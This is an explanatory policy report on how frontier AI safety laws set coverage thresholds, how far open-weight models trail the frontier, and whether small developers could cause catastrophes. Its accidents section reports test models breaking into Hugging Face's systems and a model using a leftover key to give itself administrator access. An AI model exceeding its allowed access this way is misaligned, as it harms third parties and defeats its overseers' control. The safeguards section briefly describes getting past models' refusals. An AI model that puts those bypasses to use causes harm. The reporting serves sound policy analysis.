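New York started with broader definitions and then narrowed them. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on the New York State Senate website, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above 100 million dollars. It also counted a model distilled from one of these as a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than 5 million dollars. This clause directly addressed one way a company can get a capable model cheaply.

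Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended text has no distillation clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The original definition might have excluded a small company that distilled a model, because it spends little on compute. But it would have covered a laboratory that spends heavily on compute and sells nothing, which the revenue test misses.

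The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It divides duties much as California's law does, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research on AI.

DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists the act's penalties of $1 million to $3 million under provisions for all frontier developers. The New York State Senate's text lets the attorney general seek those penalties only from large developers. Relying on the guide would lead small developers to overestimate their legal risk and the public to overestimate the law's power over small developers.

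Illinois uses the same two triggers, 10^26 FLOP and 500 million dollars. It goes further than the other two states by requiring an outside audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028 and apply only to large frontier developers. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

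The Illinois audit checks whether the company complies with the law, including the requirement to follow its own safety plan. A company could pass with a weak plan if the plan covered the required subjects and the company followed it.

### The EU's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the model, regardless of the company's revenue. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses systemic risk. The company that puts the model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can try to show that its model is not dangerous enough to justify these duties.

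The European Commission can designate smaller models on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider a model's test results, how many parameters it has, and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission can also change the threshold itself, for example if better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

This power addresses the main weakness of a fixed compute threshold, but the Commission can use it only on models it knows about. The developer of a model below 10^25 FLOP does not have to tell the Commission that the model might be dangerous. OSHA has a similar problem with chemical plants, because it chooses many of its inspection targets from companies that have already filed a plan.

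### A federal bill whose thresholds can only rise

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create three tiers of developer. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It grew out of a draft package that the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the most serious bipartisan effort so far to pass broad AI legislation.

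The lowest tier includes any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

The revenue test for the large tier is much easier to meet than California's. Fifty million dollars over three years averages about 17 million a year, roughly a thirtieth of California's figure. The spending test would probably determine whether most laboratories fall in the large tier. But the bill requires a laboratory to meet both tests, so one that has spent 5 billion dollars and earned nothing is in the lowest tier.

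Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also need a safety plan, a yearly audit of whether they followed it, and a place on a public register. For the very large ones, a licensed outside organisation would assess at least every six months whether the plan was good enough, which is a more demanding test than the Illinois auditors will apply.

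Developers in the lowest tier would have few duties, but the bill would enforce those duties more strictly than the states do. Its fine of up to $1 million per violation per day would apply to every frontier developer. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

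The bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The thresholds must be reviewed every two years to decide "whether an increase is warranted". The same clause requires the official to set the thresholds so that they cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. If evidence showed that models trained with 10^25 FLOP had become dangerous, the official would be required to cover them but could not do so unless Congress passed another law.

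As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold could cover more and more ordinary companies, and a threshold that can only rise addresses that worry. Cheaper computing could also let developers build dangerous models below the threshold, which the EU can address through its power to designate smaller models. Both could happen at once, so an official who could move the thresholds in both directions would be better placed to respond.

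The bill would also make it harder for states to fill the gap. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, it would stop them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for frontier AI's catastrophic risks, and it is aimed at laws like the three state acts. States could still regulate how people use AI. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

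Six companies have agreed to outside audits under a voluntary White House accord. The accord covers only companies that sign it, which avoids arguments about thresholds but lets a company that does not want an auditor decline to sign.

### The case for covering only the largest developers

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argued in August 2026 that the risk is currently concentrated in a few developers. If so, a high threshold covers most of the risk while exempting most companies. The argument would weaken if smaller companies caught up.

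Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for rules based on the company. They counted five to ten US firms building the most advanced systems. Regulators have few people who understand this technology, and money alone will not quickly produce more. An agency that supervised hundreds of companies would spread these experts thinly and might miss something important at one of those five to ten.

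They also want to protect startups. A large company can pay lawyers and safety staff out of its revenue, but a small one may have to take engineers off its product. Rules that only large companies can afford could reduce competition and leave the market to the companies that worry regulators most.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a rule, once it applies, should cover more than individual models, because some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly and let a foreign government steal it, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. They imagine a company with a highly capable AI agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Examining each model separately might miss the danger of connecting them.

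Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because developers keep changing their models and the systems around them. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if its internal controls fail.

Their sample trigger, which they offer only as an illustration, covers any developer that spent more than 1 billion dollars on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Three states have instead adopted a revenue test of 500 million dollars. Spending reflects how much AI work a company is doing, and a laboratory living on investors' money can spend heavily years before it earns much revenue. The argument for entity-based rules therefore supports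 a spending test better than a revenue test.

A company might try to stay below a spending limit by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the tactic would be obvious in such a small industry. But the FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as a company that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled through one. Read literally, this definition leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. That looks like a drafting mistake, but a company's lawyers might try to use it.

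In October 2026, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover startups. Training costs partly support his claim. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost a little over $100 million at 2024 prices, one of 10^25 would have cost a little over $10 million. A startup with good investors can afford that, and the cost should be lower now.

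Writing a safety plan and paying for a yearly audit could be a serious burden for a company with 30 employees, but publishing a page of basic facts about a model and reporting any disaster it causes would take very little time. The startup argument is therefore strong against applying every duty at 10^25 FLOP and much weaker against applying a few light ones. It also does little to explain why California exempts smaller frontier developers from penalties, since any company above 10^26 FLOP has paid for a very expensive training run.

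Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for the largest companies could leave out too much. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier might help many people make biological weapons. They think the largest developers would still need special rules, but write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate everyone else. A second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of smaller firms built the dangerous systems. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who can possess certain models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without agreement between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about making hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure harder to attack.

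### Problems with counting compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather not rely on training compute at all. Their main example is o1, a model OpenAI released in late 2024 and had trained to work through a problem before answering. It did better on many tasks when it had more time to work. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computing a model uses to answer questions.

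The total is also hard to define. Developers often use one model to write training material for another, and a law has to specify whether the computing for that material counts. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, so they repeat some of the work. If a model keeps learning after its release, its training may never end. A model above the threshold could even discover a more efficient design for its successor, which would then fall below the threshold.

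SB 53 settles part of this by counting fine-tuning and other later changes toward the total, but it does not mention failed runs or training material written by other models. If California, New York and Illinois settled these points differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. A developer close to the threshold would also have a reason to choose the counting method that gave the lowest total.

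These are good reasons not to use compute as the only trigger, but weaker reasons to drop it, because spending has similar problems. An accountant has to decide whether a researcher's salary counts as AI spending if the researcher works on both AI and search engines, and a more efficient algorithm reduces both the compute and the money a developer needs. All three state laws combine a compute threshold with a revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan say such a combination could be a sensible intermediate step.

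### Triggers based on dangerous capabilities

If compute is an unreliable sign of danger, rules could instead cover any model that can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give companies a reason not to test for such abilities. A developer whose tests found a dangerous ability would become subject to the rules, but without testing it could say that it knew of none.

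A simple calculation shows how the incentive works. Suppose a test costs c and the company values what it would learn at B. Without a capability trigger, the company runs the test if B is greater than c. Now suppose there is a probability p that the test will reveal a dangerous ability, and that the rules would then cost the company R. It will run the test only if

B > c + pR.

In an invented example, a company would run a test that costs 1 million dollars and is worth 3 million to it. If the test has a 20% chance of triggering rules that cost the company 15 million, the expected cost rises to 4 million and the company skips it. The extra cost, pR (here 20% of 15 million), is highest for the models most likely to be dangerous, which are the ones that most need testing. But a company that suspects a danger also has more to gain from finding out, since it may want to avoid lawsuits or a disaster,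 so the effect could be smaller than the formula implies.

This matters because the public learns much of what it knows about dangerous capabilities from the developers' own tests. Researchers also disagree about which test results should cause alarm, and a dangerous ability may appear partway through training, when it is hardest to measure. In a note, Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that it might still be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities, if legislators wrote the rule cautiously.

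The problem is worst when a rule depends on what the company knows. PSM classifies flammable liquids by their actual flash point, so an employer gets no exemption by failing to measure it. An AI law could likewise cover a dangerous model whether or not anyone had tested it. A company would then gain no legal advantage by not testing its model, but it could still hope that nobody else would test it.

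Legislators could instead require the tests. That duty would need its own trigger, one a company can check beforehand, such as compute or spending. SB 53 already works in this order for large frontier developers. It covers a company based on revenue and compute, and the company must then state in its safety plan which capabilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. A covered company does not escape the law by avoiding the tests, though it has some freedom to choose thresholds that its models are unlikely to cross.

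### Four developers compared

Four imaginary developers show how the triggers differ in practice:

- A giant has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It had 30 billion dollars in revenue last year and has spent 40 billion on AI over three years.
- A well-funded laboratory has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has spent 3 billion dollars over three years, half of it last year, and has no revenue.
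- A startup has taken an open-weight model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and has modified it with another 10^23. Its revenue is 5 million dollars.
- A biology specialist has trained a model on DNA and protein sequences with 10^24 FLOP. Its revenue is 20 million dollars.

| Rule | Giant | Laboratory | Startup | Biology specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer with basic duties | Probably not covered | Not covered |
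| EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk | Covered | Covered if it offers the model in the EU | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large frontier developer | Frontier developer, lowest tier | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| White House accord | Only if it signed | Only if it signed | Only if it signed | Only if it signed |

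The laboratory is the clearest case of a powerful developer avoiding requirements because its revenue is too low. Under the state laws it needs no safety plan, and in Illinois it needs no audit. Most of its remaining duties are also weaker than they look. The states require a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a laboratory with no revenue may never have to publish one because it may have no product. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but in California and New York it would not face the civil penalties described above if it failed to.

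Under the federal bill, the laboratory already meets the spending test, so if it sold 51 million dollars' worth of services, it would join the large tier and need a safety plan and a yearly audit. In California it would need almost ten times as much revenue, all earned in one calendar year.

The startup's model has all the abilities of one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, plus whatever the startup has added. But California defines a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use, and the startup has used a thousandth of the threshold. Excluding the original training from the startup's total fits that definition better, though a regulator might argue that it should count because the law includes it in the total for the model. DWT gives similar advice about New York, saying that companies which only build applications on other developers' models are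 not frontier developers.

The EU addresses this situation more directly. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 suggest treating a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that threshold is 10^26, and the startup has again used a thousandth of it. The company that trained the original model keeps its own duties, but it may not know what the startup has done with the model. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing, so a rule based on how much computing a modification takes will not cover it.

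The biology specialist is below every compute and money threshold, but raising more money would not necessarily bring it under the rules. Even if it trained a new model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earned 1 billion dollars a year, the state laws would apply only if the model was a foundation model. The company could argue that a protein-design model neither produces general output nor performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The EU can designate smaller models, but only general-purpose ones, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger counts only research aimed at broad abilities. The specialist's best defence against coverage would be the kind of model it makes, much as T2 fell outside the two main chemical rules because of the chemicals in its reactor.

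## Whether a small AI developer could cause a catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois place most of their AI safety duties on developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue, so it matters how much harm a smaller developer could do. On September 29, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill aimed at models costing more than 100 million dollars to train. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered. He thought a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

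Newsom did not name a small model that worried him. He separately complained that the bill ignored how people used a system, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### Replies to the veto

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the replies on his blog, thezvi. Most questioned Newsom's sincerity, because he had recently worried that the bill would have a chilling effect and was now complaining that it spared smaller models. Michael Cohen pointed out that the governor could have asked the bill's author for a broader version, or started with rules for large models and extended them later. Mowshowitz doubted that a lower threshold would have made Newsom more likely to sign.

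The governor could have been right about small models even if he was insincere, and a few people addressed whether he was right. Kelsey Piper thought there were very good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as keeping barriers low for startups. Samuel Hammond wrote that the risk was greatest in frontier models. Ashwinee Panda called the veto message "remarkably prescient", arguing that distillation would give small models dangerous abilities.

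The bill would have applied to some companies that never trained a large model. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered anyone who spent 10 million dollars or more developing or modifying a covered model. It would not have applied to cheaper modifications, and removing a model's safeguards usually costs little.

### Four ways to obtain a capable model

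A company with little money can train a specialised model, modify an open-weight one, distil a stronger one or rent one. In most of these cases it relies on a model that another AI company built, so a law that covers that other company may reduce the danger even if it doesn't apply to the small one.

| Method | Who stands upstream | What the upstream company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Train a specialised model | Often only a supplier of computing power | Refuse to supply the computing, if it knows what it is for |
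| Modify an open-weight model | The original developer, which may itself be below the legal thresholds | Test the model before release, but not recall it afterwards |
| Distil a stronger model | The stronger model's developer, often a large one | Watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts |
| Rent a model | The model's developer, often a large one | Monitor use, refuse requests and withdraw access |

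A specialised model can be cheap to train because it has to learn only one subject. SB 1047 would have put duties on companies that supplied the computing for large models, but a small training run would not have triggered them. Training a specialised model is therefore the method most likely to leave nobody in the supply chain with a specific duty to prevent a catastrophe.

The original developer of an open-weight model makes the important safety decisions before anyone downloads it, but the laws may not cover that developer either. Z.ai, a Beijing company that makes the GLM series of open-weight models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That is about a fifth of the $500 million threshold in the three state laws. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that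 continued, it would pass the threshold in 2028, and because the laws use the previous year's revenue, Z.ai could not become a large frontier developer until 2029.

Z.ai is much larger than T2, though. Investors valued it at 65 billion dollars in July 2026, and it counts as small only because the law measures size by revenue. But much smaller companies can build on the models it has released.

Distillation can make a model look cheaper to develop than it was. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, but that figure left out the cost of training the stronger model it had used as a teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives this example and proposes counting the teacher's training, along with any answers bought from another company's model.

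They would not count the cost of open resources that a developer downloads free from somebody else, because that cost is often impossible to find out and anyone else can use the same resources. They suggest an exception for resources the same developer released recently. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave out the cost of the first half. A startup that modifies another developer's open-weight model would still have a very low total.

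Distillation is hard to prove from outside. The security firm Graphistry found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as leading US models on cybersecurity tests. Its researchers suggested that Z.ai might have distilled it from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Axios reported the suggestion in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) and received no reply from Z.ai. Similar performance is weak evidence of copying, since two companies can reach the same level independently. GPT-5.5 had also been public for less than eight weeks.

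Renting an AI model gives a small company the most ability for the least effort. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. It did not need to train its own frontier model to do this. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the startup's research system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run.

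The proof was harmless, but the same arrangement could give a small company access to dangerous abilities. Anthropic would still control the model and could cut the customer off, but it might not understand what the customer had connected the model to, or notice a mistake in the customer's safety measures.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. Closed models are those whose parameters the developer keeps private. If a closed model first reached a test score s at time t_closed(s), and an open-weight model first reached it at t_open(s), the lag is

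L(s) = t_open(s) − t_closed(s).

*How far behind are open models?* calculates this lag for many scores on each test and leaves out any score that no open-weight model has reached yet. That tends to make the average lag too short, because the longest lags are the most likely to be left out.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of AI models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically trained beginner could do to ones that need an expert. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

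AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on their own. It simulated a company network of about 20 machines and designed a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Before stalling, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, and that model was not at the frontier of hacking ability. The headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far behind V4-Pro is.

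The table compares several recent estimates, including some from the research group Epoch AI, which summarises its work in *Open-weight models*. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with earlier US models, and the lags given are the gaps between their release dates.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
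| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's hacking ability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a simulated network | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3's hacking ability | 6–7 months |

The estimates all put the best open-weight models several months behind, but they do not show a clear trend because the tests differ. AISI's range was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and then narrowed, while Epoch's later estimate for hacking is near the top of AISI's new range. Not every developer keeps up. FutureSearch mentions a CAISI estimate that V4-Pro was eight months behind.

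When the best models are improving quickly, a model only months behind them can be much less capable. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability it had measured in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Google Chrome's code into a working attack. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a similar result for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

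Open-weight models are still good enough to help an attacker. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but the updates containing them had not yet reached users.

### Capable models below the compute thresholds

Several of these models trail by only a few months and also fall well below the legal compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimated that models from five leading open-weight developers were trained with between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws.

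Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 148 on Epoch's index of overall ability, while Grok 4, which the US company xAI had released six months earlier, scored 147. The difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch put Grok 4's training compute at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5's, but labels that figure speculative. Even if the figure is several times too high, a model far below the US threshold matched one above it within months.

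OpenAI's GPT-5 had already scored higher than Kimi K2.5 in August 2025, so this low-compute model trailed the frontier by at least five and a half months. At 2024 prices of a little over $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, training Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $6 million. The developer would also have had to pay for staff, experiments and failed attempts, and the compute estimates may leave out some of that work. A small company probably could not have made Kimi K2.5 for $6 million, but it could download the finished model for free.

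Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that if developers found ways to improve models other than making the first stage of training ever larger, many more companies might produce frontier models, and regulators could no longer monitor only a few famous ones. So far he looks about half right. Cheap models have become very capable, but the most capable models still come from a few large developers.

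### Safeguards at smaller developers

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by the nonprofit SaferAI. The model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Z.ai had also not published a safety framework for GLM-5.2. California requires such a framework from every large frontier developer.

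CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it never refused when they asked it to build attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The two evaluations probably differ because an openly malicious request is easier to recognise than a technical task that a security researcher might also need help with.

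These refusals matter less once a model is public, because people who run it on their own computers can train it not to refuse. The developer also can't monitor their conversations or close their accounts. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again.

The tests compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, so they do not really show whether small developers are more careless than large ones. OpenAI and Google are very large, and both have also released open-weight models, which they cannot recall either. A small company that kept its model on its own servers could monitor users much as Anthropic does, if it paid for the staff. Large companies' safeguards also fail. The Next Web reports that researchers at Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get around those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company with a closed model can at least fix such problems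 after release.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The delay was better than nothing, but any controls inside the downloaded model would have the same weakness as GLM-5.2's refusals.

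### Evidence of deliberate misuse

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has the most direct evidence that criminals use these models. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models, or with model access bought from illegal resellers. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than those of hackers working without such tools.

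However, the NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The software was also easy to detect, though future versions might be stealthier.

This is good evidence of harm but weak evidence that small developers can cause a catastrophe. The NCSC did not report how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, which may well have come from large developers. The attackers were also not AI developers in any useful sense. A criminal gang would be unlikely to obey a law requiring it to publish a safety plan, so a rule could affect its behaviour only through the company that made the model.

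A faster version of a familiar attack could still be catastrophic if it hit enough organisations at once. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the agency feared attackers could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. As of early November, experts had not yet seen the exploitation of flaws rise as much as their discovery.

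Biology is the other area that worries governments, and the evidence is harder to interpret. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. This trial is much better evidence than a model's score on written questions, because laboratory work also takes practical skill.

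But a trial of this size could miss a moderate effect. If each of two groups has n people and a proportion p of the unaided group succeeds, the smallest difference that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

d = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

If the trial split its participants evenly, into groups of about 76, and half of the unaided novices could complete a task, the smallest improvement it could reliably detect would be about 23 percentage points. An improvement from 50% to 60% would probably not have been statistically significant, but it could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

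The models have also improved since. Anyone can now download GLM-5.2, which has about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and is therefore at least as capable overall as the models in the trial. Among the large developers, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as reaching the company's lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that already exist. This is the company's judgement about its own model, not a measurement of how much novices gain from it. The 2025 result is still useful, but it offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

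Neither the trial nor the hacking tests covered models trained only on biological data, which come closest to the small, specialised models Newsom described. Such a model could be valuable to an expert but nearly useless to a novice, who might not know what to ask it or how to use the answer. It could therefore make a few skilled people more capable without increasing the number of people who can do harm. It might be less likely than a general chatbot to help a random criminal, but a skilled attacker could combine the two.

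### Accidents

Nobody at T2 meant to hurt anyone, so the closer comparison in AI is a system that does serious damage its developer did not intend. Evidence about criminals is a poor test of whether AI could cause that kind of disaster.

The clearest recent example happened at OpenAI, one of the largest developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and had lowered their safeguards for the test. The models were meant to attack the test environment, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

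Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described an earlier incident in which AI agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. In a separate test on the same day, another model found a digital key that agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. OpenAI said the models had been trying to complete cybersecurity tests. T2 also had early warnings when its first batches overheated and operators brought them under control. Both companies continued their work after seeing the system do something they had not planned.

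The comparison has limits. T2 did not understand its reaction, whereas OpenAI was testing its models for this kind of ability. A break-in at a technology company is also far less serious than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's definition of a catastrophe. And the state laws are designed to cover developers like OpenAI, so this was not an accident at a developer they leave out.

A small company could have the same sort of accident if it gave a capable model access to the internet and did not contain it properly. An open-weight model would probably do less damage at present, since GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack. That limit would not apply if the company rented a stronger model. The company might also have nobody whose main job was security, just as a small chemical plant may have no full-time safety specialist.

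OpenAI's accident also showed the value of models that anyone can run. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thought this was overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

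### Whether others have time to prepare

Supporters of rules for the largest developers can accept much of this and still argue that new dangers appear at the frontier first. If a large company must test its models and report what it finds, everyone else gets a warning before cheaper models catch up. AISI calls this interval "preparation time".

Events so far mostly support the first part of the argument. The large jumps in hacking ability in April came from Anthropic and OpenAI. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC announced another step up. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explained that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, even though AISI had planted no flaw for them to find. The NCSC linked its warning to the progress of frontier models, not to a surprise invention by a small company.

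The second part depends on how quickly people can use the warning. If L is the lag, d is the delay before defenders learn of a new ability and r is the time they need to respond, the time left over is

W = L − d − r.

Suppose a large developer discovered a dangerous ability in its model just after sending California a quarterly risk summary, and the state learned of it only from the next one. If open-weight models gained the same ability six months after the discovery, only three months would remain to prepare. That would be enough for a software company that could fix its product in a month, but not for a hospital that needed four months to replace old equipment.

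Published lags usually start at a model's release. The real interval could be longer, because developers may find a danger well before then, or shorter, because they might not recognise what a model can do until customers start using it.

Six months is much too short for most lawmaking. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. If legislators waited for a dangerous ability to appear at a large company before starting to write a rule for small ones, open-weight models would probably have that ability long before the rule applied. Preparation time is more useful for steps that agencies and companies can take quickly under existing powers, such as fixing software or checking who is buying dangerous materials.

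The argument also assumes that large developers are ahead in every field. That assumption is reasonable for general-purpose models, which benefit from enormous amounts of computing power. But a small laboratory with unusual biological data could be the first to build a model with a narrow, dangerous ability, without any earlier warning from a larger company.

One company's earlier experience with a hazard does not prevent accidents elsewhere unless the knowledge reaches the people who need it. When T2 began making its fuel additive in 2004, it did not understand the hazard, although Afton Chemical did and had more than 40 years' experience with the same product.

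## The argument from chemical firms to AI rules, premise by premise

The main chemical safety rules did not cover the process that killed four people at T2, and several AI laws place most of their duties on the largest developers. It is tempting to conclude that AI laws should cover small developers too. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of small chemical firms with small AI developers, so the following argument is a reconstruction of how someone might reach that conclusion:

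1. A small operator can cause a severe accident.
2. The chemical rules missed T2 because regulators aimed them at large sites.
3. AI rules omit small developers in the same way.
4. Small AI developers can cause comparable harm.
5. So AI rules leave a similar gap.
6. So lawmakers should widen the coverage of AI rules.

The closest published comparison is a blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), which its author called a thought experiment. It discusses whether AI rules could borrow from laws that require companies to register hazardous substances. One of these, the EU's REACH law, applies to companies that make or import large amounts of a substance, so it too depends on quantity, not company size.

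### Small firms can cause severe accidents

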